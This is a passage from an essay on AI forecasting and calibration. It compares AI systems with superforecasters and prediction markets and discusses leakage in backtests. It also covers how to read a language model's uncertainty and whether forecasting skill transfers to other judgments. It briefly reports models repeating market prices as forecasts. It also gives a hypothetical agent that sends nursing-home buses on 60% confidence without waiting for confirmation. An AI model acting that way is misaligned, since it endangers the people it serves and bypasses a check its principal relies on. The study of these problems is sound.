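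People disagree about whether AI systems will now clearly outperform human forecasters. Alexander expects the answer to become clear in the next year or two. He quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is due to chance and no forecaster can remove it. If they are right, the best people and the best AI systems will have similar scores near that limit, and forecasting tests will become less useful for distinguishing good judgment from very good judgment.

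### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, answered the July announcement within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The human forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But the institute lists the old human data among its caveats and acknowledges that the statistical link to the 2024 data gets weaker with time.

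The comparison is also biased in the other direction, in favor of the humans. A reader commenting on the article by Bastani and colleagues pointed out that the human score is the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than a typical member, while each model competed alone. This mattered more in 2025, because the leading entries now combine several models.

FutureEval addresses much of Good Judgment's objection, because its Pros forecast as a team, at the same time as the bots, and could talk to each other. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus to support its case, because the Pros had until then led "by a large margin". That margin had almost disappeared in the spring result, which Metaculus published in September. FutureEval doesn't test patient updating over months, where a human team may still have an advantage.

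The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment had already complained that another round of the same design would only provide a more recent comparison. It wants a contest with continual updating and questions from public and private decision makers.

### Copying a price and improving on it

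Good Judgment also objected that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were forecasting or repeating market prices. This was a reasonable concern, because Bastani and colleagues had found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price.

An AI can get a good score by repeating a prediction market's price. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, which found the forecasts well calibrated overall. But a well-calibrated price can still leave room for improvement. Suppose a market gives each of 100 storms a 40% chance of flooding a town, and 40 do. The market is perfectly calibrated, and an AI that repeats its price gets a Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster who studied the tides and could tell that half of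 the storms had a 60% chance and the other half 20% would improve that score to 0.20. The 0.04 improvement is the forecaster's own contribution, while the AI's whole score comes from the traders' forecasts.

Deferring to a reliable prediction market can be good judgment. But the score doesn't show whether the system could have reached a similar forecast without the market price. A mayor with a question about her sea wall needs to know this, because there is no prediction market on that question.

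Dominus measured how much ForecastBench's entrants add to the market. The benchmark subtracts the market's squared error from the entrant's, so submitting the market's own figure gives an adjusted score of exactly zero. Dominus compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with that zero and randomly resampled the questions to see how far each entry's average moved. Of these entries, 442 did worse than the market by more than chance would explain.

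No entry did demonstrably better than the market once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because, across 527 tests, some entries could look better by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and two of them, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, looked better than it before the correction. Chance alone would produce about two such results if none of the 90 had a real advantage.

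Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, which is a little too harsh. The test used the market's price on the day the forecasts were due (Brier score 0.077), but entrants were given the price from ten days earlier, which was less accurate (0.084). An entrant that submitted the price it was given would have a Brier Index of 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored 70.9 or lower. This count doesn't account for luck, but it suggests that most systems would have done at least as well by repeating the price in the prompt.

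The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above the copier's 70.9, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. Without it, the p-values for their advantages over the market are 0.017 and 0.004. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who entered the comparison in 2024 before anyone knew the outcomes. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out in July for ranking first on market questions, and many of the same outcomes probably went into Dominus's test.

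ForecastBench's own models score much better when they are given the market price. The institute runs them on identical questions with and without it. Their typical index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still below what copying the price would have scored. These models can't search for news, so a full system that can would presumably do much better than 51.5 without the price. The main leaderboard can't show how much better, because every system on it gets the price.

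None of this proves that a particular system copies market prices. For one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, but half of all the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Competent forecasters will nearly agree on questions like whether people will walk on Mars next month. A system could also match the market closely because it looked up a newer price or read the same news as the traders, and outside entrants don't publish their prompts. The case for copying is much stronger with GPT-4.5, because of its exact matches and because it couldn't look anything up. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

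Paleka and colleagues propose showing every system the market price and scoring only its improvement on that price, so a system that copied the price would get no credit. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives an example of human forecasters improving on a market. It compares the company's forecasts for 16 races in November 2026 with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, on the day before the vote. Good Judgment's Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won a race in Alaska that was still undecided. The superforecasters had given the Democrats better odds than the market in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all three. However, the results of 16 races on one night are far from independent, so a single correct hunch that Democrats would do well could account for most of the difference.

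The Financial Times tested for an edge of this kind in July 2026, using the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the newspaper compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI only matched the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 decision, it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices, and the newspaper concluded that it lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%.

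This is suggestive evidence about one system. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can cover only about fourteen decisions, and on many of them there is little room to improve on the market. A correct forecast of 100% where the market probability was 92% improves the Brier score by 0.0064. If that forecast had been wrong, the log score penalty would have been infinite, so one success is weak evidence about whether such certainty was wise. Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers has to move whenever the market moves. That is true of a system that relies on them as heavily as this one did, but a developer could build one that forms its own estimate before it sees any price.

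### Leaked answers and short horizons

The Financial Times test was a backtest, in which the AI had to predict decisions that had already happened as if they were still to come. Researchers like backtests because they don't have to wait months for the answers, but those answers can leak into the test. The newspaper took precautions against this, but Paleka and colleagues show that a backtest needs many.

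The way a test question is chosen can reveal its answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 wants questions whose answers are already known, and picks one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because the question could only have been settled by then if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away. The problem is worse when researchers write questions afterwards from news reports, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a certain block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Even crude classifiers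 could answer over 80% of one such set correctly.

Search engines can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. One result had the wrong date. Another was an article about the Electoral College, which a search engine would connect to that query only if it was built after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Models' training data may also extend past the date their developers state. GPT-4o, whose official knowledge cutoff was October 2023, gave the correct date of a summit in mid-November 2023 after the researchers told it that its cutoff was November. It may have guessed the date, because the press had discussed the meeting beforehand. Paleka and colleagues claim that readers can't rule out that leaks inflated the results, but they don't claim to have shown this for any particular result.

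ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid these leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet, so their results are more trustworthy than those of a backtest. But scoring has to wait for the outcomes, so the tests lean toward questions that resolve soon. FutureEval's spring questions opened between January and mid-April and resolved by the end of May. ForecastBench includes longer questions, but it ranks new systems after 50 days, when only the quickest have resolved. Superforecasters answered 90 of its market questions in July 2024, and two years later it could score them on only 57.

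This tilt hardly matters for the mayor's decision tonight, because her storm is two days away. It would matter if she asked whether to spend the town's savings on a higher wall for the storms of the 2050s. No AI system has a track record on questions like that, and no superforecaster has much of one either.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking two commercial AI systems for the probability that the US and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who belongs to a movement working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside the range in which these systems are reliable. He admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views, but he argued that in the past AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. We can't tell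 from either system's record whether he was right to discount the answer, because both records consist almost entirely of other kinds of questions.

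## Three ways to read a language model's uncertainty

The 1% and 2.2% that Alexander got for the treaty were numbers that two AI systems wrote in their answers, and the contest forecasts start from numbers of the same kind. Such a number is one natural way to read a system's credence. A second is the probability that a language model computes for each piece of text it might write next. A third is the model's behavior, since answering, declining and checking each make sense at some levels of confidence and not at others. These readings often disagree, so anyone scoring a model's uncertainty has to choose which to use.

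### Token probabilities and sampled answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into token probabilities, which add up to 1. Suppose the mayor asks whether the inland road will flood tonight, yes or no. At the start of its answer, the model might give "yes" 0.56 and "no" 0.24, with the rest spread over other words. Its token-based confidence in "yes" is then 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24), or 70%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that this is the only confidence signal that nobody has to ask for or interpret.

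Longer answers can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording can understate how likely the model is to give that answer. Suppose the mayor asks when the sea will be highest. A tester puts her question to the model ten times, and each time the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Four answers say "nine in the evening", three say "9 pm", two say "21:00" and one says "3 am". The most common wording makes up only 40% of the answers, but 90% of them name the same hour.

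Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, tries to separate doubt about the facts from doubt about wording. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, apply it in these steps:

1. Ask the same question several times (five, in their study).
2. Have a second language model judge which answers mean the same thing, and group them.
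3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version counts the answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread.

If a group has probability p, it contributes −p ln p to the entropy. The total is 0 when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the answers spread over more meanings. The mayor's ten answers have an entropy of 1.28 when grouped by wording. When they are grouped by meaning, nine fall in one group and one in the other, and the entropy drops to 0.33 because most of the apparent doubt was about how to write the time.

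Low semantic entropy shows only that the model keeps giving the same answer. If it has read the tide table for the wrong harbor, all ten answers may agree and be wrong. Token probabilities also work less well for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. After a page of argument ending in "so the road will flood", the word "yes" is nearly certain, even if the argument was weak. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) makes this point and notes that researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Many commercial systems also don't show users token probabilities.

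### Stated numbers and revealing actions

Users do see verbalized confidence, which is a probability or a phrase of doubt in the answer itself. The model produces the text "70%" the same way it produces any other text, by choosing likely tokens one after another. This process does not ensure that the number matches the probability of the answer it describes.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the two readings match in 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. On individual questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probability was 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. One reason is that many models give nearly every answer an 8 or a 10 out of 10, which leaves little variation to compare. The stated numbers still carry some information, though. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use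 Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examined the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. From that activity, a simple statistical model could predict 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence. Much of what it used to predict one did not help predict the other, so each reading seems to capture only part of the model's internal information about its uncertainty.

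Decision-level uncertainty is the uncertainty a model shows through its actions, such as how much it bets. In a pilot study with fictional coins, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) found that a model's judgments were about 99% right when it staked 40,000 coins or more, and much less reliable when it staked little. A tester can also watch whether a model abstains, looks something up or asks for help. These actions need interpreting, because they depend on what the model tries to avoid as well as on how confident it is. A model may also decline to give a number because it thinks the evidence doesn't support a precise one, which is different from having low confidence.

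### What post-training does to calibration

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the log score, which is proper, so this stage rewards honest probabilities. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that people prefer. That reward usually depends on the answer and not on the probability behind it, so the model no longer gains anything by keeping, say, a 30% probability on another answer.

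Early findings were mixed. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models could predict fairly well which questions they would get right, though less well on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) recounts that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. It also shows that which measure does better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

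More recent measurements still find that post-training worsens calibration. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the calibration error of stated confidence averaged 0.191 for base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and 0.287 for models tuned to follow instructions. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the token scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 4.1 before its probabilities matched its accuracy. That correction lowers 98% confidence in a choice between two options to 72%. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) takes one explanation from earlier research, that the reward models which stand in for human raters during post-training give higher scores to confident statements whatever the quality of the answer. The effect is extreme in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models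 with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

Larger models differ widely in calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 69.3% of them, and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning effort set very high, on 65.3%. Claude had a calibration error of 0.120 and a Brier score of 0.227, while GPT-5.2 had 0.395 and 0.433. GPT-5.2 would have had a far better Brier score if it had assigned 50% to every question. Both models are about a year old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration.

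Calibration also varies with language. On exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, averaged over seven models. In English the two errors were about equal. A model's stated confidence may therefore be much less reliable in another language than a check in English would suggest.

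### Training that rewards honest doubt

If post-training damages calibration because it rewards only the answer, an obvious remedy is to reward the stated probability as well. Damani and colleagues (2025) have a model give an answer and a confidence q, and reward it with correctness minus a Brier penalty:

y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one given with full confidence earns −1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

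p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is q = p, which gives a reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood as its confidence. The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

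The log score is also proper, but it would not work in the same place. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would learn to give wrong answers to questions it had a reasonable chance of getting right.

Other researchers fine-tune models directly on better-calibrated statements of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such method and reports that the gains carry over to other ways of measuring confidence. When the researchers sampled several answers and averaged the model's stated confidence in the most common one, training cut the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. But these other measurements still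 relied on the model's stated confidence, so they don't show that training changed its token probabilities for the answers, or its behavior.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) start from behavior. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose telling the model in the question that a wrong answer will cost points, and how many. Take any confidence level t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points while "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose credence in its answer is c can then expect to earn, by answering:

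c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives c − t. So answering raises the expected score only when c is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and even a wild guess raises the expected score.

The level t is an action threshold, the probability above which acting (here, answering) is better than not acting, given how bad each kind of error is. Under this grading, a model can show good judgment about its own knowledge without stating a number, but it has to change its behavior when the penalty changes.

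### Whether models act on the confidence they state

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, many of them small or inexpensive versions, act on the confidence they state. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, answering improves the expected score only above 91% confidence, and at 100 only above 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models kept answering almost everything. GPT-5-mini did so while stating an average confidence of 67%. Its stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but it should have abstained more as the penalty rose and didn't. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide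 whether to answer made hardly any difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves to the models' stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.688 to −0.004, so the model's output already contained the information needed for better decisions. For Gemini 3 Flash, whose stated confidence averaged 89%, the same correction raised the score only from −0.517 to −0.169, because many of its wrong answers came with confidence above the threshold, which no decision rule can fix.

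Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o erred in the other direction, by abstaining too readily. When it had to answer all 1,000 multiple-choice questions, it got 63.7% right. When they let it abstain and told it that it was better to be "safe than sorry", it abstained on 56.6%, mainly where its token-based confidence had been low, and got 69.1% of the rest right. In another version, they told it to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the threshold at only 46%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer even questions on which its confidence was 80%.

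They also showed that low confidence can cause abstention. They measured the difference in Gemma's internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from Gemma's activity on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. The push toward high confidence made Gemma answer more questions without adding to its knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

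The wording of the instruction may explain part of the conflict between these two studies. The threshold instruction that worked on GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. A tester who tried only the original wording might have concluded that Gemma could not use a threshold.

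A model's bets can contradict the confidence it states. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for their confidence about future events, then showed them market odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. The models bet on the side their stated beliefs favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Most of the models, including the GPT ones, had picked the right side when betting on a fair coin, so the arithmetic didn't cause the mismatch. But market odds are evidence, so a model that said 70% and then saw the market at 20% might reasonably have changed its mind. Its bet would then contradict only its earlier belief.

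The second experiment by Pal and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave the models trivia questions and a search tool, which they described as reliable, and told the models to search only when unsure. The models tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate for most and close to zero for some. Across all the experiments, better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent than others (the average correlation was 0.17). A good calibration score on a fixed set of questions would therefore have been a poor guide to whether a model would look things up when it should.

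Newer and stronger models do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, some about probabilities and some requiring a decision. They also described the same decision in three ways. For the kidney patients, they told the model that it should order a test if the probability of disease exceeds 33%, that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, or that testing is a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. All three imply a threshold of one in three.

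GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they plotted, switched close to the right point under every description. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, and often chose to "bet" only at a higher probability. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did. These results suggest progress over those of Wang and colleagues, though the tasks differ as well as the models. Deciding whether to test a patient may be easier for a model than withholding an answer, because much of its training has rewarded answering.

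Even a strong model's stated probability may leave out some of the information it has about a case. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, reasoned that if a stated probability contains all the information the model has gathered about a patient, the model's choice of diagnosis should not improve a prediction of whether the patient is ill. Adding the choice improved predictions by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout but only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. A stated probability can also depend on chance. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, and about half of the variation in the final probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write. Asking several times and combining the answers, as Metaculus's bots do, is a sensible precaution.

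*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a correlation of 0.76 between the beliefs models stated and the beliefs inferred from their choices. Yet in 35% of batches, the models never selected an option they had rated highest. Such choices aren't always mistakes, because an experimenter may have good reason to try a less promising option if it would teach them something.

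### Consistent and wrong

A model could act exactly as its stated confidence implies and still be badly wrong about the world. In the paper on reported confidence, Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and had to either commit to it or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The average gap was 0.16 in AUROC, a measure of discrimination on which guessing scores 0.5.

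Such a gap could appear even if a model's ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness. If the model withdraws every answer it rated below some cutoff, its ratings will predict the withdrawals perfectly. To test this explanation in the four models that don't reason before answering, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). Stated confidence seems to partly reflect a readiness to commit that has little to do with the evidence. Among the reasoning models, stated confidence still predicted commitment better than correctness, but it was no longer clearly worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers.

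Joshi reports an extreme case of overconfidence in a chess variant where each player secretly chooses which piece the opponent must capture to win. On every turn, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a move and its probabilities for where the opponent's secret piece was. It made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given a probability above 50%, and only one was the secret piece. A calibrated player would have been right at least 31 times. Part of the explanation is that easily captured pieces are less likely to be the secret one, but the exposed pieces were visible on the board, and a careful player would have lowered their probabilities. This was a weak model on an unusual task, and the results for four other configurations rest on only 8 to 24 captures each. The model could still win games in which it was wrong about the secret piece, so a tester who recorded only wins and losses would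 have missed the problem.

### When a model says 60% and acts as if certain

Suppose the mayor has put an AI agent in charge of transport for the nursing home. She asks whether the inland road will stay open until midnight. The agent says yes, with 60% confidence. When a tester repeats the question 20 times, the agent answers yes 19 times. It then sends the buses without waiting for the county to confirm that the road is clear.

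The 60% and the 95% agreement may not conflict. A model that is 60% confident in yes and has to answer yes or no should say yes every time, because yes is the better guess. The agreement measures how stable the answer is, and even a perfectly stable answer can be based on an old map. The action is harder to reconcile with the stated 60%. Suppose leaving at once by an open road is 1 point better than waiting, and driving into a flood is 9 points worse. The action threshold is then 90%. At 60%, leaving at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 3.6, or −3 points, relative to waiting.

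Only a record of similar cases can show which reading was right. If the road stayed open on 60 of 100 such nights, the stated 60% was perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Treating the 95% agreement as a forecast would score 0.36, and treating the action as a forecast of 100% would score 0.40. Sending the buses at once every night would have lost 300 points. But if the road stayed open on 95 nights, the stated number was much too low, and sending the buses at once every night would have gained 50 points.

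The mayor should score the reading she will use. If she asks for a probability and makes the decision herself, that reading is the stated number, which a forecasting test scores. If the agent acts for her, she needs a record of its actions that includes the times it should have checked and accounts for the consequences of each error, because an excellent forecasting score would not have stopped the buses. Token probabilities and sampled answers are mostly useful to developers, who can use them to find out why a model goes wrong or to build an automatic check that sends doubtful answers to a person. Developers need to test that check separately on the questions it will be used for.

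Scoring actions takes more work than scoring numbers. A single action shows only whether the agent's confidence was above or below its threshold for acting, and an agent that sent the buses might have been overconfident or might have given too little weight to the passengers. To tell these apart, a tester has to vary how bad each kind of mistake would be over many cases, as Smolin and Wilder did.

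### Knowing which answers are wrong

Whichever reading the mayor scores, she can't tell from good average calibration which answers to distrust. Piran also treats calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones as different properties. Take two models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. One gives 60% confidence every time. The other gives 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, so that a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. The first model should then abstain on everything, and scores 0. The second should give only its 50 confident answers, and scores 45 − 15 = 30. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.81, while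 the first model's is 0.5.

Real models are often closer to the first. In Kumaran's tests of the models that answer without reasoning first, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated confidence, and between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probabilities. Agents have similar trouble judging when to act. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites a benchmark of 263 paired tasks, in which an agent should carry out one task of each pair and leave the other alone, so an agent that always acts or never acts would fail. The best of 17 leading models had a paired accuracy of 59.5%, and skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at recognizing which ones to leave alone.

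## Whether forecasting skill carries over to other judgments

Forecasting scores are a useful test of general judgment only if the weak claim is right, that forecasting skill is correlated with skill at other judgments. If it is, the mayor could expect sensible advice about her evacuation from an adviser with a good record of forecasting elections and oil prices. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim in people, but tests on AI systems have barely begun.

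### Superforecasters on other problems

Mellers and colleagues compared superforecasters with less accurate tournament forecasters and university students on a set of problems that required no predictions. About 340 people took part in each of two online surveys.

Some problems tested how participants interpreted words that express probability. Participants read that it was "likely" or "almost impossible" that an event would happen by a certain date, then gave the probability they thought the writer meant and the lowest and highest plausible readings. The superforecasters gave narrower ranges than the other groups, significantly so in 15 of 20 comparisons, and placed "almost certain" and "almost impossible" further apart. But their interpretation of a phrase varied from event to event about as much as everyone else's.

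Other problems tested coherence. In one problem, 1% of women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Participants had to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The probability is only 7.8%, because most positive results come from the far more numerous healthy women. The table gives the share of each group who answered correctly.

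| Problem | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the chance of cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Turning down a test that can't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Asking for the same fact about both suspected senders of a message | 41% | 36% | 32% |

The problem about the useless test resembles the mayor's choice of phone calls, since a call is worth her time only if the answer could change her order. Superforecasters recognized this far more often than students did, but their lead over the other forecasters could be due to chance. All the differences on the message problem, where guessing would get a third of the answers right, could also be due to chance.

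Scores on the different kinds of problem were only loosely related, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.39. Mellers and colleagues combined them into one score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. After correcting for measurement error, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.84. The researchers suggested that good judgment may be more of a single ability than people had supposed.

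The corrected figures are less impressive than they look. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the combined score's reliability, so the reliabilities must have been only about 0.40 and 0.51. Reliabilities this low mean that the separate scores agreed poorly. The correction treats the disagreement as noise, but it could also mean that the problems measure different abilities, which is the question at issue. Comparing an elite group with students also tends to produce larger correlations than studying ordinary forecasters would.

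This leaves a modest version of the weak claim, which is that people who forecast well also reason better about evidence, and perhaps about what to find out. None of the problems required anyone to weigh lives against livelihoods, notice a nursing home nobody had mentioned, or think of a new option.

### The habits of accurate forecasters

Some of people's forecasting skill may carry over to other judgments, partly because accurate forecasters have habits that are useful elsewhere. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The most accurate were better at spotting patterns, knew more about politics and were more open-minded, meaning they could judge an argument without favoring their own side. They also spent longer on their forecasts and revised them more often.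 Intelligence had a correlation of only 0.23 with accuracy, though the participants were already well above average, which tends to weaken such correlations. Kokotajlo reports that a statistical model combining traits, working conditions and habits had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy.

In his earlier study of experts, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes forecast better and were less overconfident. Kokotajlo adds that Tetlock still finds hedgehogs valuable, because they do the deep thinking that produces detailed theories and interesting questions, which foxes can weigh and combine. A hedgehog who raises a question that somebody else answers well gets no credit for it in a forecasting score.

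*Predicting progress* provides the most direct link between forecasting and a trait that psychologists associate with wisdom. It reports a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's knowledge has limits, consistently predicted accuracy, while fluid intelligence and political ideology did little to predict it. Humbler participants updated their forecasts more often and gave better-calibrated ranges. This is encouraging for the weak claim, but humility is only one component of wisdom, and the one that most obviously helps with calibration.

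Seeing a diverse set of other people's forecasts did not improve accuracy in that tournament, although working in teams had helped in the Good Judgment Project. The project's teams also shared articles and argued about the evidence, which may explain the difference. Knowing a subject does not guarantee accuracy either. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) found that social scientists' forecasts were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models.

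Technique can raise a forecasting score. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in a four-year tournament. Kokotajlo notes that when forecasters reported which of the lessons they had used, only one was associated with greater accuracy: looking at how often similar events had happened before. The mayor could use this method to estimate how many people will obey an evacuation order. But such short training is unlikely to improve anyone's choice of goals, so even people can raise their forecasting scores somewhat without getting better at choosing goals.

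### What changes when a model learns from outcomes

General-purpose AI models that forecast better also tend to be better at other tasks. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites ForecastBench's finding that models with better Brier scores also did better in Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers and choose the one they prefer. This is weak evidence of a special link between forecasting and other abilities, because a larger model trained on more text usually improves at many things. A more informative test is to train a model on forecasting alone and see what else improves.

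In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 questions whose answers were known. The model saw news headlines from before each event, gave a probability, and received the negative of its Brier score as a reward. On 1,265 later questions from Polymarket, combining seven forecasts from the trained model gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, and calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Polymarket's own prices were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.151. The only other test was simulated betting on the same questions, so the experiment did not test whether the improvement in forecasting carried over to other judgments.

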